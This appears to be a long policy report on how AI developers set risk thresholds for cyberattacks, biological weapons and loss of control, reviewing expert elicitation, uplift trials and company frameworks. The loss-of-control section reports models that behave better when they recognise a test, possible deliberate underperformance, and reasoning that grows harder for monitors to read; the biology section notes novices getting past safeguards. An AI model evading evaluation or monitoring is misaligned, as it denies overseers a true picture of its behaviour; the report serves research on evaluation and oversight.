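The nine specialists disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while an amount has no such limit. But their disagreement about amounts also grew as the test tasks became harder, and a threshold for future models depends on those harder cases.

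The experts also varied in how well they recognised that they might be wrong. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that the most unusual estimates always came with the widest ranges. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently after overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

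In the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the language model's estimates with the humans'. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of amounts were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, although the instructions said that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too.

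The eight scenarios without human experts may therefore understate the danger. In two of them, state-backed espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation even shows that AI from late 2025 reduced expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimates, which assumed that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to the overly narrow ranges it gave.

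This is still some of the most useful evidence on whether separate teams would set the same threshold. Nine people had the same information and a chance to discuss it, yet they continued to differ widely on several inputs. However, they were only estimating the inputs, so we don't know whether the thresholds they chose would have differed as much.

### Are the numbers just opinions?

A sceptic could say that this method only turns opinions into numbers. Nobody has measured how the ability to solve a hacking competition task affects a ransomware gang's chance of success. An expert who says 0.3 instead of "fairly likely" hasn't learned anything new. Averaging nine experts' answers helps cancel out their individual mistakes, but not the ones they share. The simulation can then turn these estimates into a smooth curve that looks like measured data.

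Murray and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against using their exact results to make decisions and list many omissions. For example, their cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Extreme outcomes are another weakness, because rare disasters could account for much of the expected harm but are hard for people to estimate.

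Murray and colleagues reply that verbal thresholds depend on the same guesses as numerical ones but leave them unstated. A company that says its model doesn't "significantly" increase the risk of cyberattacks has to assume something about how many people would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Unless the company writes those assumptions down, critics can't tell which one they disagree with. Murray and colleagues add that a predicted "significant" rise in damage can almost never be shown to be clearly wrong, unlike a predicted tenfold rise.

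Anterola and colleagues published every input to their cyber model, so readers can discover that the verdict on public access barely depends on the AI's most advanced skills, and that two routes to the same probability give answers that differ by a factor of seven. Readers could not have found either problem if the paper had included only the conclusion that public access posed a severe risk.

A little evidence also suggests that experts can recognise a bad estimate. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with false explanations. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was one person judging attacks that didn't involve AI, for which there are past incidents to draw on. It doesn't show that experts would notice a bad estimate about a model that nobody has built.

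The reply therefore justifies publishing the numbers, but not setting a legal limit at whatever level they imply. The studies also don't independently confirm one another, because Murray and Campos worked on both modelling papers and on the scoring of company frameworks, and Anterola and colleagues borrowed their method and some of their figures.

### Can outsiders tell when a model has crossed the line?

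Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has met a threshold defined in words, and sometimes the company can't either. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many models already met one of its weapons thresholds on a literal reading, but that this reading was not what the threshold meant.

Even when an outsider knows that a model has crossed a threshold, the framework may leave unclear what the company must do next. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own practices than as promises the public can enforce.

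Test scores are less vague, but outsiders need to know how the company ran the test to interpret them. CyberGym, for instance, is a set of 1,507 tasks that use real software flaws. The best success rate in a public study of the full set was about 20 per cent. OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, using only some of the tasks and its own testing software. GPT-5.5 is newer and may well be much better, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the choice of tasks or the testing software.

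The threshold Anterola and colleagues propose would be easier to check. A tester would give the model a fixed amount of computation and a fixed number of attempts at the simulated attack. Completing the whole attack would trigger stronger safeguards. The computation has to be fixed because models do better with more of it. In one study, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt in the test might therefore succeed for a criminal who gives it more computation.

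Their rule for handling luck doesn't work as they intend. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, they would act only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, called Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would still be enough to make them act.

The number of attempts makes a much bigger difference. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only about a 5 per cent chance of failing sixty in a row. Two testers could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, unless they agree on the number of attempts beforehand. Anterola and colleagues say testers should fix this number in advance, but they don't propose a figure.

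Checking the safeguards is even harder. To find out whether vetting keeps criminals out, an outsider would need to know how often people pass identity checks with false documents, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often someone steals a legitimate user's account. The company holds most of this information, and Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can demand it for a threshold that applies to every company.

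### Does crossing the line predict more harm?

A threshold could do well on the other three questions and still mark a point where nothing important changes. Ideally, researchers would predict how much harm a model above the threshold will cause, then compare the prediction with what happens. Murray and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Researchers could publish predictions before an experiment that measures how much AI helps attackers, or compare forecasts with the attacks that security companies observe. Neither of their papers reports trying either one.

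Murray and colleagues do offer one prediction that others could check. It involves BountyBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to find, exploit or repair real software flaws. One of their scenarios implies that once models can do all of these tasks, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

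If the increase comes, it may be hard to know what caused it. AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks after a model's release might have happened anyway. It is also hard to tell when a threshold has worked. If a company adds strong safeguards because its model has crossed the threshold, and no extra attacks follow, the safeguards may have prevented them or the threshold may have been meaningless.

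Models that anyone can download could help separate these explanations, because users can remove the safeguards. Suppose such a model completes the simulated attack on a company network, but successful attacks on real companies don't increase over the next two years. That would be a good reason to doubt that the test predicts harm, unless defences had improved a great deal.

The increase might also be too small to see in the available statistics. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate for public access is about 14 per cent of their estimate for all cybercrime, and the confidence interval around that estimate spans a factor of ten. Researchers would be more likely to detect the increase if they measured particular types of attack the same way every year. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 will eventually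 provide some of this information.

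## Can a biological threshold be set while experts disagree about laboratory skill?

AI models now answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that a leading model scored 43.8 per cent in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, while virologists working within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent. By April 2026 the best models scored about 52 per cent. If a lack of knowledge stops most people from making a biological weapon, AI has removed much of that obstacle.

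But laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample uncontaminated or how to tell by looking whether cells are healthy. People acquire this knowledge by practice and find it hard to put into words. A novice who lacks it might fail even with perfect instructions.

Some researchers think others exaggerate the barrier posed by laboratory skill. In 2025 Brent and McKelvey argued that models could already guide a user accurately through the recovery of a live virus, and Chan and colleagues treat that analysis as the main challenge to the more reassuring view. However, accurate written guidance doesn't show that a novice could carry it out in the laboratory.

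Companies can't avoid this dispute because they define their biological thresholds by what people could do with a model's help. Anthropic's lower threshold covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's High level for biology covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. A company can't determine from a test score alone whether a model meets either definition.

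### Fourfold uplift at a computer

The largest measured uplift comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions.

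Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

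The models often did better alone than when novices used them. This suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, and that people could gain more from the same models as they learn to use them.

Chan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, a test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in which teams planned attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models then available.

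### Two trials in real laboratories

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had about three days to complete a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

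If AI made no difference, an apparent uplift at least as large as this threefold one would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

The pilot is more useful for showing how a chatbot's help could go wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which the researchers tried while designing the study, often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed not to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

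*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that used low-risk materials to represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

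The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

On the main measure, four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

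The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reported that the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group's success rate was 69 per cent, against 55 per cent for the other group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group got further at 21 of them.

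After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include a moderate reduction in the chance of success, no effect and a doubling.

Zhang and colleagues had used models of roughly the same generation, so the contrast with their fourfold result probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers to questions that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe.

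The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have detected a problem from a photograph. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

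### The trial could easily have missed a doubling

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that many more people would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result.

| Completion of the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
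|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast before the result | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners and the forecasters both expected AI to more than double the success rate, and both overestimated how well novices would do without it. The second mistake also matters for thresholds, because a company can't calculate how many more people could succeed with a model's help without knowing how many could already succeed.

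*Forecasting Social Science* (Della Vigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied 100 projects and found that people, on average, overestimated the effects of experimental treatments, though their forecasts were still informative. If experts overestimate uplift in the same way, a threshold based only on their predictions might be too low. But the study is weak evidence about biological weapons, because most social science experiments have little in common with making one.

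The low success rates also made the trial much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 per cent). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group under the usual two-sided test. They would need about 250 under the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for improvement. That is still more than three times as many as the trial had.

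The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't make novices five times as likely to succeed at this kind of work, but it isn't good evidence that the models had no effect.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that conventional tests of statistical significance make sense for such studies, because people and laboratories vary so much. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how AI helps them. Developers could then see which kinds of help to block. But somebody would still have to run larger trials to determine whether uplift is above or below a numerical threshold.

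Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the Hong trial, says it cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year. He thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger constraint than money, and would like researchers to run such trials about twice a year. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues were still relying on the Hong trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory, and the best evidence on hands-on skill was by then about models more than a year old.

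### Help with one step, or with several

Making and using a biological weapon takes several steps, and a person who fails at any one of them fails altogether. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the person has completed the earlier ones. The following table uses invented probabilities for four unnamed steps.

| Step | Without AI | AI helps with knowledge | AI also helps with hands-on work |
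|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| B, knowledge and skill | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C, hands-on skill | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| D, hands-on skill | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| All four | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 125 |

In the middle column, a model helps enormously with step A, but the attacker still fails 499 times out of 500. Good results on written tests may exaggerate the danger, because the difficult steps keep the overall chance of success low however well the attacker understands the science.

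The help still matters. The chance of success has quadrupled, and for a weapon that could kill millions, a rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 may be intolerable. But there is little room for further improvement at step A, where even a perfect model could only raise 80 per cent to 100, increasing the overall chance by a quarter. A small improvement in hands-on help could then raise the overall chance more than a large improvement in test scores. In the last column, the model doubles the chance at each of steps C and D, which quadruples the overall chance again.

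The calculation also assumes only one way to complete each step. Anterola and colleagues point out that some steps have alternatives, so a single low probability can understate the danger. Suppose an attacker who reaches step D can try three methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With AI helping only at step A, the chance of overall success would rise from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 175. The real increase would probably be smaller, because someone who lacks the skill for one method may lack it for all three.

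People who succeed at one step also tend to succeed at others. In the internet group of the Hong trial, about 18 per cent completed one of the three core tasks, and about 12 per cent completed another, which they could attempt only after succeeding at the remaining one. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 2 per cent of the group (0.18 × 0.12) would have completed the whole sequence, but 6.6 per cent did. That is only five people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few capable people do far better than the averages imply.

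Hands-on steps may also become automated. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which instructions written by an AI model controlled a laboratory robot. Anterola and colleagues conclude that physical barriers still limit attackers but are eroding, so anyone who relies on them has to keep checking that they still hold. None of the systems they discuss has demonstrated the whole process of making a weapon.

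### Should trials study novices or experts?

Novices are worth studying partly because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they had the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. Even if each expert were a hundred times as likely to succeed, novices would still account for most successful attacks.

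But this assumes that experts are as unlikely as anyone else to want to kill, and that each attack does the same harm. Known attackers have often had scientific training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the deadly anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. An expert's attack might also do much more damage than a non-expert's.

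Experts may benefit from a model earlier than novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If a company waits to act until novices succeed in a laboratory trial, trained people may already have been getting dangerous help for some time.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with a basic university education in biology may gain more than novices, while specialists mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A well-funded state programme might gain little in percentage terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more because of the staff and equipment it already has. Chan and colleagues therefore want developers to report uplift separately for each type of user.

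The companies' thresholds already partly reflect this distinction. The lower ones mostly cover people with limited training, and the upper ones at Anthropic and OpenAI cover experts or expert-backed teams. The Hong trial is relevant mainly to the lower thresholds. Half its participants were studying biological subjects, so it also provides some evidence about people with basic technical backgrounds, though not about specialists.

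Testing specialists in a laboratory would be harder. They are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is original research instead of an established procedure. Specialists also differ from one another more than novices do. Researchers could reduce this last problem by comparing each specialist's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without. Righetti thinks researchers should begin piloting these trials now because the methods will take time to develop.

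Anthropic has run trials with experts, but it scored their written plans, not their laboratory work. According to Anterola and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

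All three results may reflect the same underlying uplift, even though they rose steadily towards the threshold and then fell slightly, because the trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. The newer model may also have detected the test and given less help than it could. It is also unclear what a doubled score would mean outside the trials, since a plan can earn twice as many marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

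### Three places to draw the line

A company could set its threshold at a score on written tests, an uplift in laboratory trials with novices, or an uplift in trials with experts. Each threshold would produce false alarms, where a harmless model triggers protections, and misses, where a dangerous one doesn't.

| Where the line is | What has happened so far | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
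| Written tests | Models have outscored experts since 2025 | Many, if hands-on skill is the main barrier | Fewer, unless the test leaves out the kind of help that matters or the model underperforms on purpose |
| Laboratory trials with novices | No significant uplift in completing the core sequence | Few: a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level gives at most 1 in 20 when AI makes no difference | Many in small trials, and trained people may already be getting dangerous help |
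| Anthropic's expert trials | 1.82, then 1.97, against a line of 2 | Some, because a better plan may still fail in practice | Some: if the true uplift is exactly 2, about half of all trials will measure less |

The Hong trial had a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling of the odds. A company that removed its safeguards because such a trial found "no significant difference" could easily be overlooking that much uplift.

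A threshold based on a written test, by contrast, can be crossed too early. In 2025, leading models would have crossed one set at expert performance on the Virology Capabilities Test before anyone had shown that they helped novices in a laboratory. Every comparable model would cross it too, so a company couldn't use it to tell which of them was more dangerous.

As with other ambiguous evidence, responses with greater drawbacks need stronger support. The results of a written test may be enough to trigger filters with few drawbacks, but withholding a model that could help medical researchers calls for evidence closer to real laboratory work.

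Righetti separates when a company should start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Filters for dangerous biological requests take months to develop, so a company that waits for a laboratory trial before starting will be late. A company could instead start building filters when a model does well on written tests, and refine them while researchers run the slower trials.

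### How companies have applied their thresholds

Companies have acted before they had laboratory evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold for biology, but treated it as High. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the company's threshold for uplift with weapons.

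These decisions may be consistent with one another. The companies tested different models, and Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons, like its cyberattack threshold, depends on added harm. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, whereas the control group in the Hong trial could search the internet of 2025. A model could clearly beat the 2021 tools but add less to what people can now find without it.

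Participants in the Hong trial used models including Claude Opus 4, and the result makes it more likely than it seemed in May 2025 that Anthropic's precaution was a false alarm. Righetti reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. But the trial couldn't exclude a doubling, and it left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. Its participants also had limited experience and only a four-hour introduction to AI, whereas a determined attacker might spend months learning to use it.

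The trial also has a possible conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, and a finding of low uplift suits the Forum's member developers. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers published their main measure in advance and their code afterwards, which would have made an unwelcome result hard to hide.

Anthropic kept the protections for its later models, including Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It judged that neither had reached the upper threshold, which then covered significant help for expert-backed teams seeking weapons far more destructive than any seen before. In its trials of Mythos Preview, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

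By then, Anthropic was openly unhappy with the wording of its thresholds. It wrote in the system card for Opus 4.7, a report on the model's testing and safety, that even for the lower threshold it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Many models already met the upper threshold if it was read literally. "Significant help" can mean saving an expert an afternoon in the library or supplying the one skill a team lacks. By July, Anthropic had rewritten the upper threshold so that it depended on whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

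This wording describes the danger more accurately and excludes trivial help, but it doesn't specify which test would show that a model can replace such an expert, or how often the model would have to succeed.

### The missing measurement

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a number, as they had for cyberattacks. They concluded in July 2026 that nobody could yet set a defensible numerical floor for biology.

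They wanted a measurement that could still register improvement, that specialists outside a single company accepted, and that covered the whole route from an idea to an attack. None of the candidates met all three requirements. The Virology Capabilities Test can still register improvement and several companies use it, but it covers only part of the route. Models already score near the maximum on older written questions about planning. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of the route, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders can't repeat them.

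Past biological attacks can't supply the missing evidence because sophisticated ones are so rare. Researchers can compare a model of cybercrime with millions of real offences, but for biological attacks they have to use judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. More specialists could make those estimates more careful, but they still couldn't check them against outcomes. To find out how often novices fail at the more dangerous steps, researchers would have to let novices attempt them.

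Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. Specialists would estimate how much AI helps at each step, and a Monte Carlo simulation like the one for cyberattacks would combine their estimates into a range for the overall uplift. The floor would take effect if the 90th percentile of that range were above a preset figure such as 2, which would mean at least a 10 per cent chance that AI had more than doubled the chance of success. The uplift would also have to come mainly from the difficult physical steps, because models already do so well at the written ones.

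We can roughly gauge how cautious this rule would be by applying its percentile test to the Hong trial, although the trial covered only some of the steps. The best estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. If we assume the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies a 90th percentile of about 1.9, just below the line. A trial four times as large with the same best estimate would give about 1.6. Small trials would therefore tend to trigger the rule even when their best estimate was low, so a developer that believed its model was harmless would have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

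## Why are thresholds for loss of control harder to fix than thresholds for misuse?

Thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons assume that a person wants to do harm and a model helps. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions and that no one can correct in time. It can happen without an attacker, so a developer can't set a threshold by asking how many people would try to do harm, what they lack and whether the model supplies it.

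### No past cases

Researchers can check thresholds for cybercrime against past cases, but they can't do this for loss of control because no AI system has caused a catastrophe by escaping control. Thresholds for biological misuse have nearly the same problem, since Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful, sophisticated attacks at effectively zero.

Specialists in biology can at least list the steps of an attack and estimate each one. Companies mostly cover the danger of a runaway acceleration in AI development with thresholds for automated AI research, and Anterola and colleagues don't attempt such a breakdown for it. They argue automated AI research has no single route to harm but could worsen several dangers, including loss of control and the concentration of power.

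A record without incidents is less reassuring for loss of control than for misuse. Suppose 1,000 criminals work separately and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. About ten will succeed, and the police will soon have cases to study. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes every copy fail. The expected number of failures is again ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no copies fail and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Years without an incident would be little evidence of whether the model had the flaw.

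Incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face are real examples of agents exceeding their task, but they don't show how often a lesser incident would grow into a catastrophe.

### What a model tends to do

For misuse, testers mostly need to know the most a model can do, because the attacker supplies the intention. For loss of control, they also need to know how the model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to, and how often. Two models may be equally good at hacking while only one breaks into systems that its users told it to leave alone.

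Rare behaviour is hard to test for. A model that does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks would do so about ten times a day if its users gave it ten million tasks a day. Testers who tried 1,000 tasks would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the real ones.

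A capability threshold still works for models that can't sabotage anything, since they are safe in this respect whatever their tendencies. Once a model is capable of sabotage, its developer must argue that the model won't attempt it or that somebody would notice in time.

Good tendencies may not be enough to keep an AI system under control. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, a threshold for loss of control has to account for both abilities and tendencies, and nobody has shown how to weigh one against the other.

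### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's tendencies is only useful if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. They also reported that mentions of a possible test in a model's written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of cases during one OpenAI training run.

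A share of 20.6 per cent wouldn't by itself make a test useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will see about 8 failures per 1,000 instead of 10, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises nine-tenths of them, testers will see about 1. The increase in the share is therefore more worrying than its level. The true share may also be higher than the measured one, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

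OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects the problem to get worse. In his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he predicts that models will become even more aware of both evaluation and training.

Models can recognise misuse tests too, and may do badly on purpose. But testers know what success looks like in a misuse test and can use better prompts, tools and training to push the model towards it. They can't use these methods to reveal a model's natural behaviour, because the methods change that behaviour.

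Developers have mainly fallen back on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI statement of 30 November that InfoCom covered, described this as a wider pattern in which monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

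### No agreed protection

When a model crosses a misuse threshold, its developer knows roughly how to respond, by filtering dangerous requests, restricting access to vetted users and guarding the weights. People argue about how strong these measures must be, but every leading company uses some version of them. Developers have no comparable set of measures for loss of control. In its framework, Google DeepMind suggests automated monitoring of a model's reasoning as a first measure, but says research is still needed on what to do once a model can reason in ways that monitors can't catch.

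If no known protection is adequate, the only response left when a model crosses the threshold is to stop. That brings back the pressure to find that a model hasn't crossed it.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree now on a first limit, "measured by some key metric we can track across labs", and not go beyond it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a protection that hasn't been invented yet, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

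Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen (lower is better). On OpenAI's internal test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Neither he nor OpenAI's statement gives a figure for the limit.

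The proposal doesn't require a list of dangers, or a model that behaves honestly when tested. But perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on the measure despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and concedes that figures from different developers are hard to compare because each uses different data. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's own code.

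### Danger before release

Unless they steal a model, criminals can't misuse it before its release, so release is a natural point to check a misuse threshold. But a model can act against its developer's intentions while it is still inside the company, where it may have access to research code, computing power and the training of its successors. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards.

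Internal use is already extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation inside the company that lasted more than eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that unreleased models were behind the acceleration it measured. Three of them had finished training between July and October. A threshold that a company checks only before release would have missed all the work these models did before that check.

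Outsiders also have much less evidence to work with. Anyone can test a released model, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to see its internal models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI measure different things and set different limits in their latest published thresholds. The Google DeepMind entries below come from its September 2025 framework.

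| Company | Automated AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of the work of top research teams, with two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace in one year as the yardstick | Enough access and autonomy for a model to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Lower level: a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Upper level: a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control |
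| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: full automation, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | No threshold. Related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, are topics for research |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their misalignment thresholds differently. Anthropic's depends partly on how much access a model is given, which the company can look up. Google DeepMind's depends on what the company can rule out, so a model is more likely to meet it when the tests are weak.

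For AI research, OpenAI's High level concerns the help researchers get, while Anthropic's measure and OpenAI's Critical level concern the pace of progress. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that improvement in the company's models had sped up by a factor of about 2. People probably overstate their own productivity, but faster staff also have to wait for experiments and computing power. A company could therefore pass a threshold based on help long before one based on pace.

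OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023. It doesn't appear to have published the new version by the end of November, and the recent entries on its *Safety* page on 10 November didn't include one. The April 2025 thresholds, which include none for misalignment, therefore seem to remain in force.

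### Measuring the pace instead

Anterola and colleagues couldn't calculate expected harm for automated AI research, so they propose measuring how fast AI is improving. Their test is to choose a measure of AI progress, work out its baseline trend, and check whether new models break it. If the threshold is double the baseline, developers who disagree about how a runaway acceleration would end can still agree on whether it has begun. Anterola and colleagues believe this test covers the wording used by all three companies.

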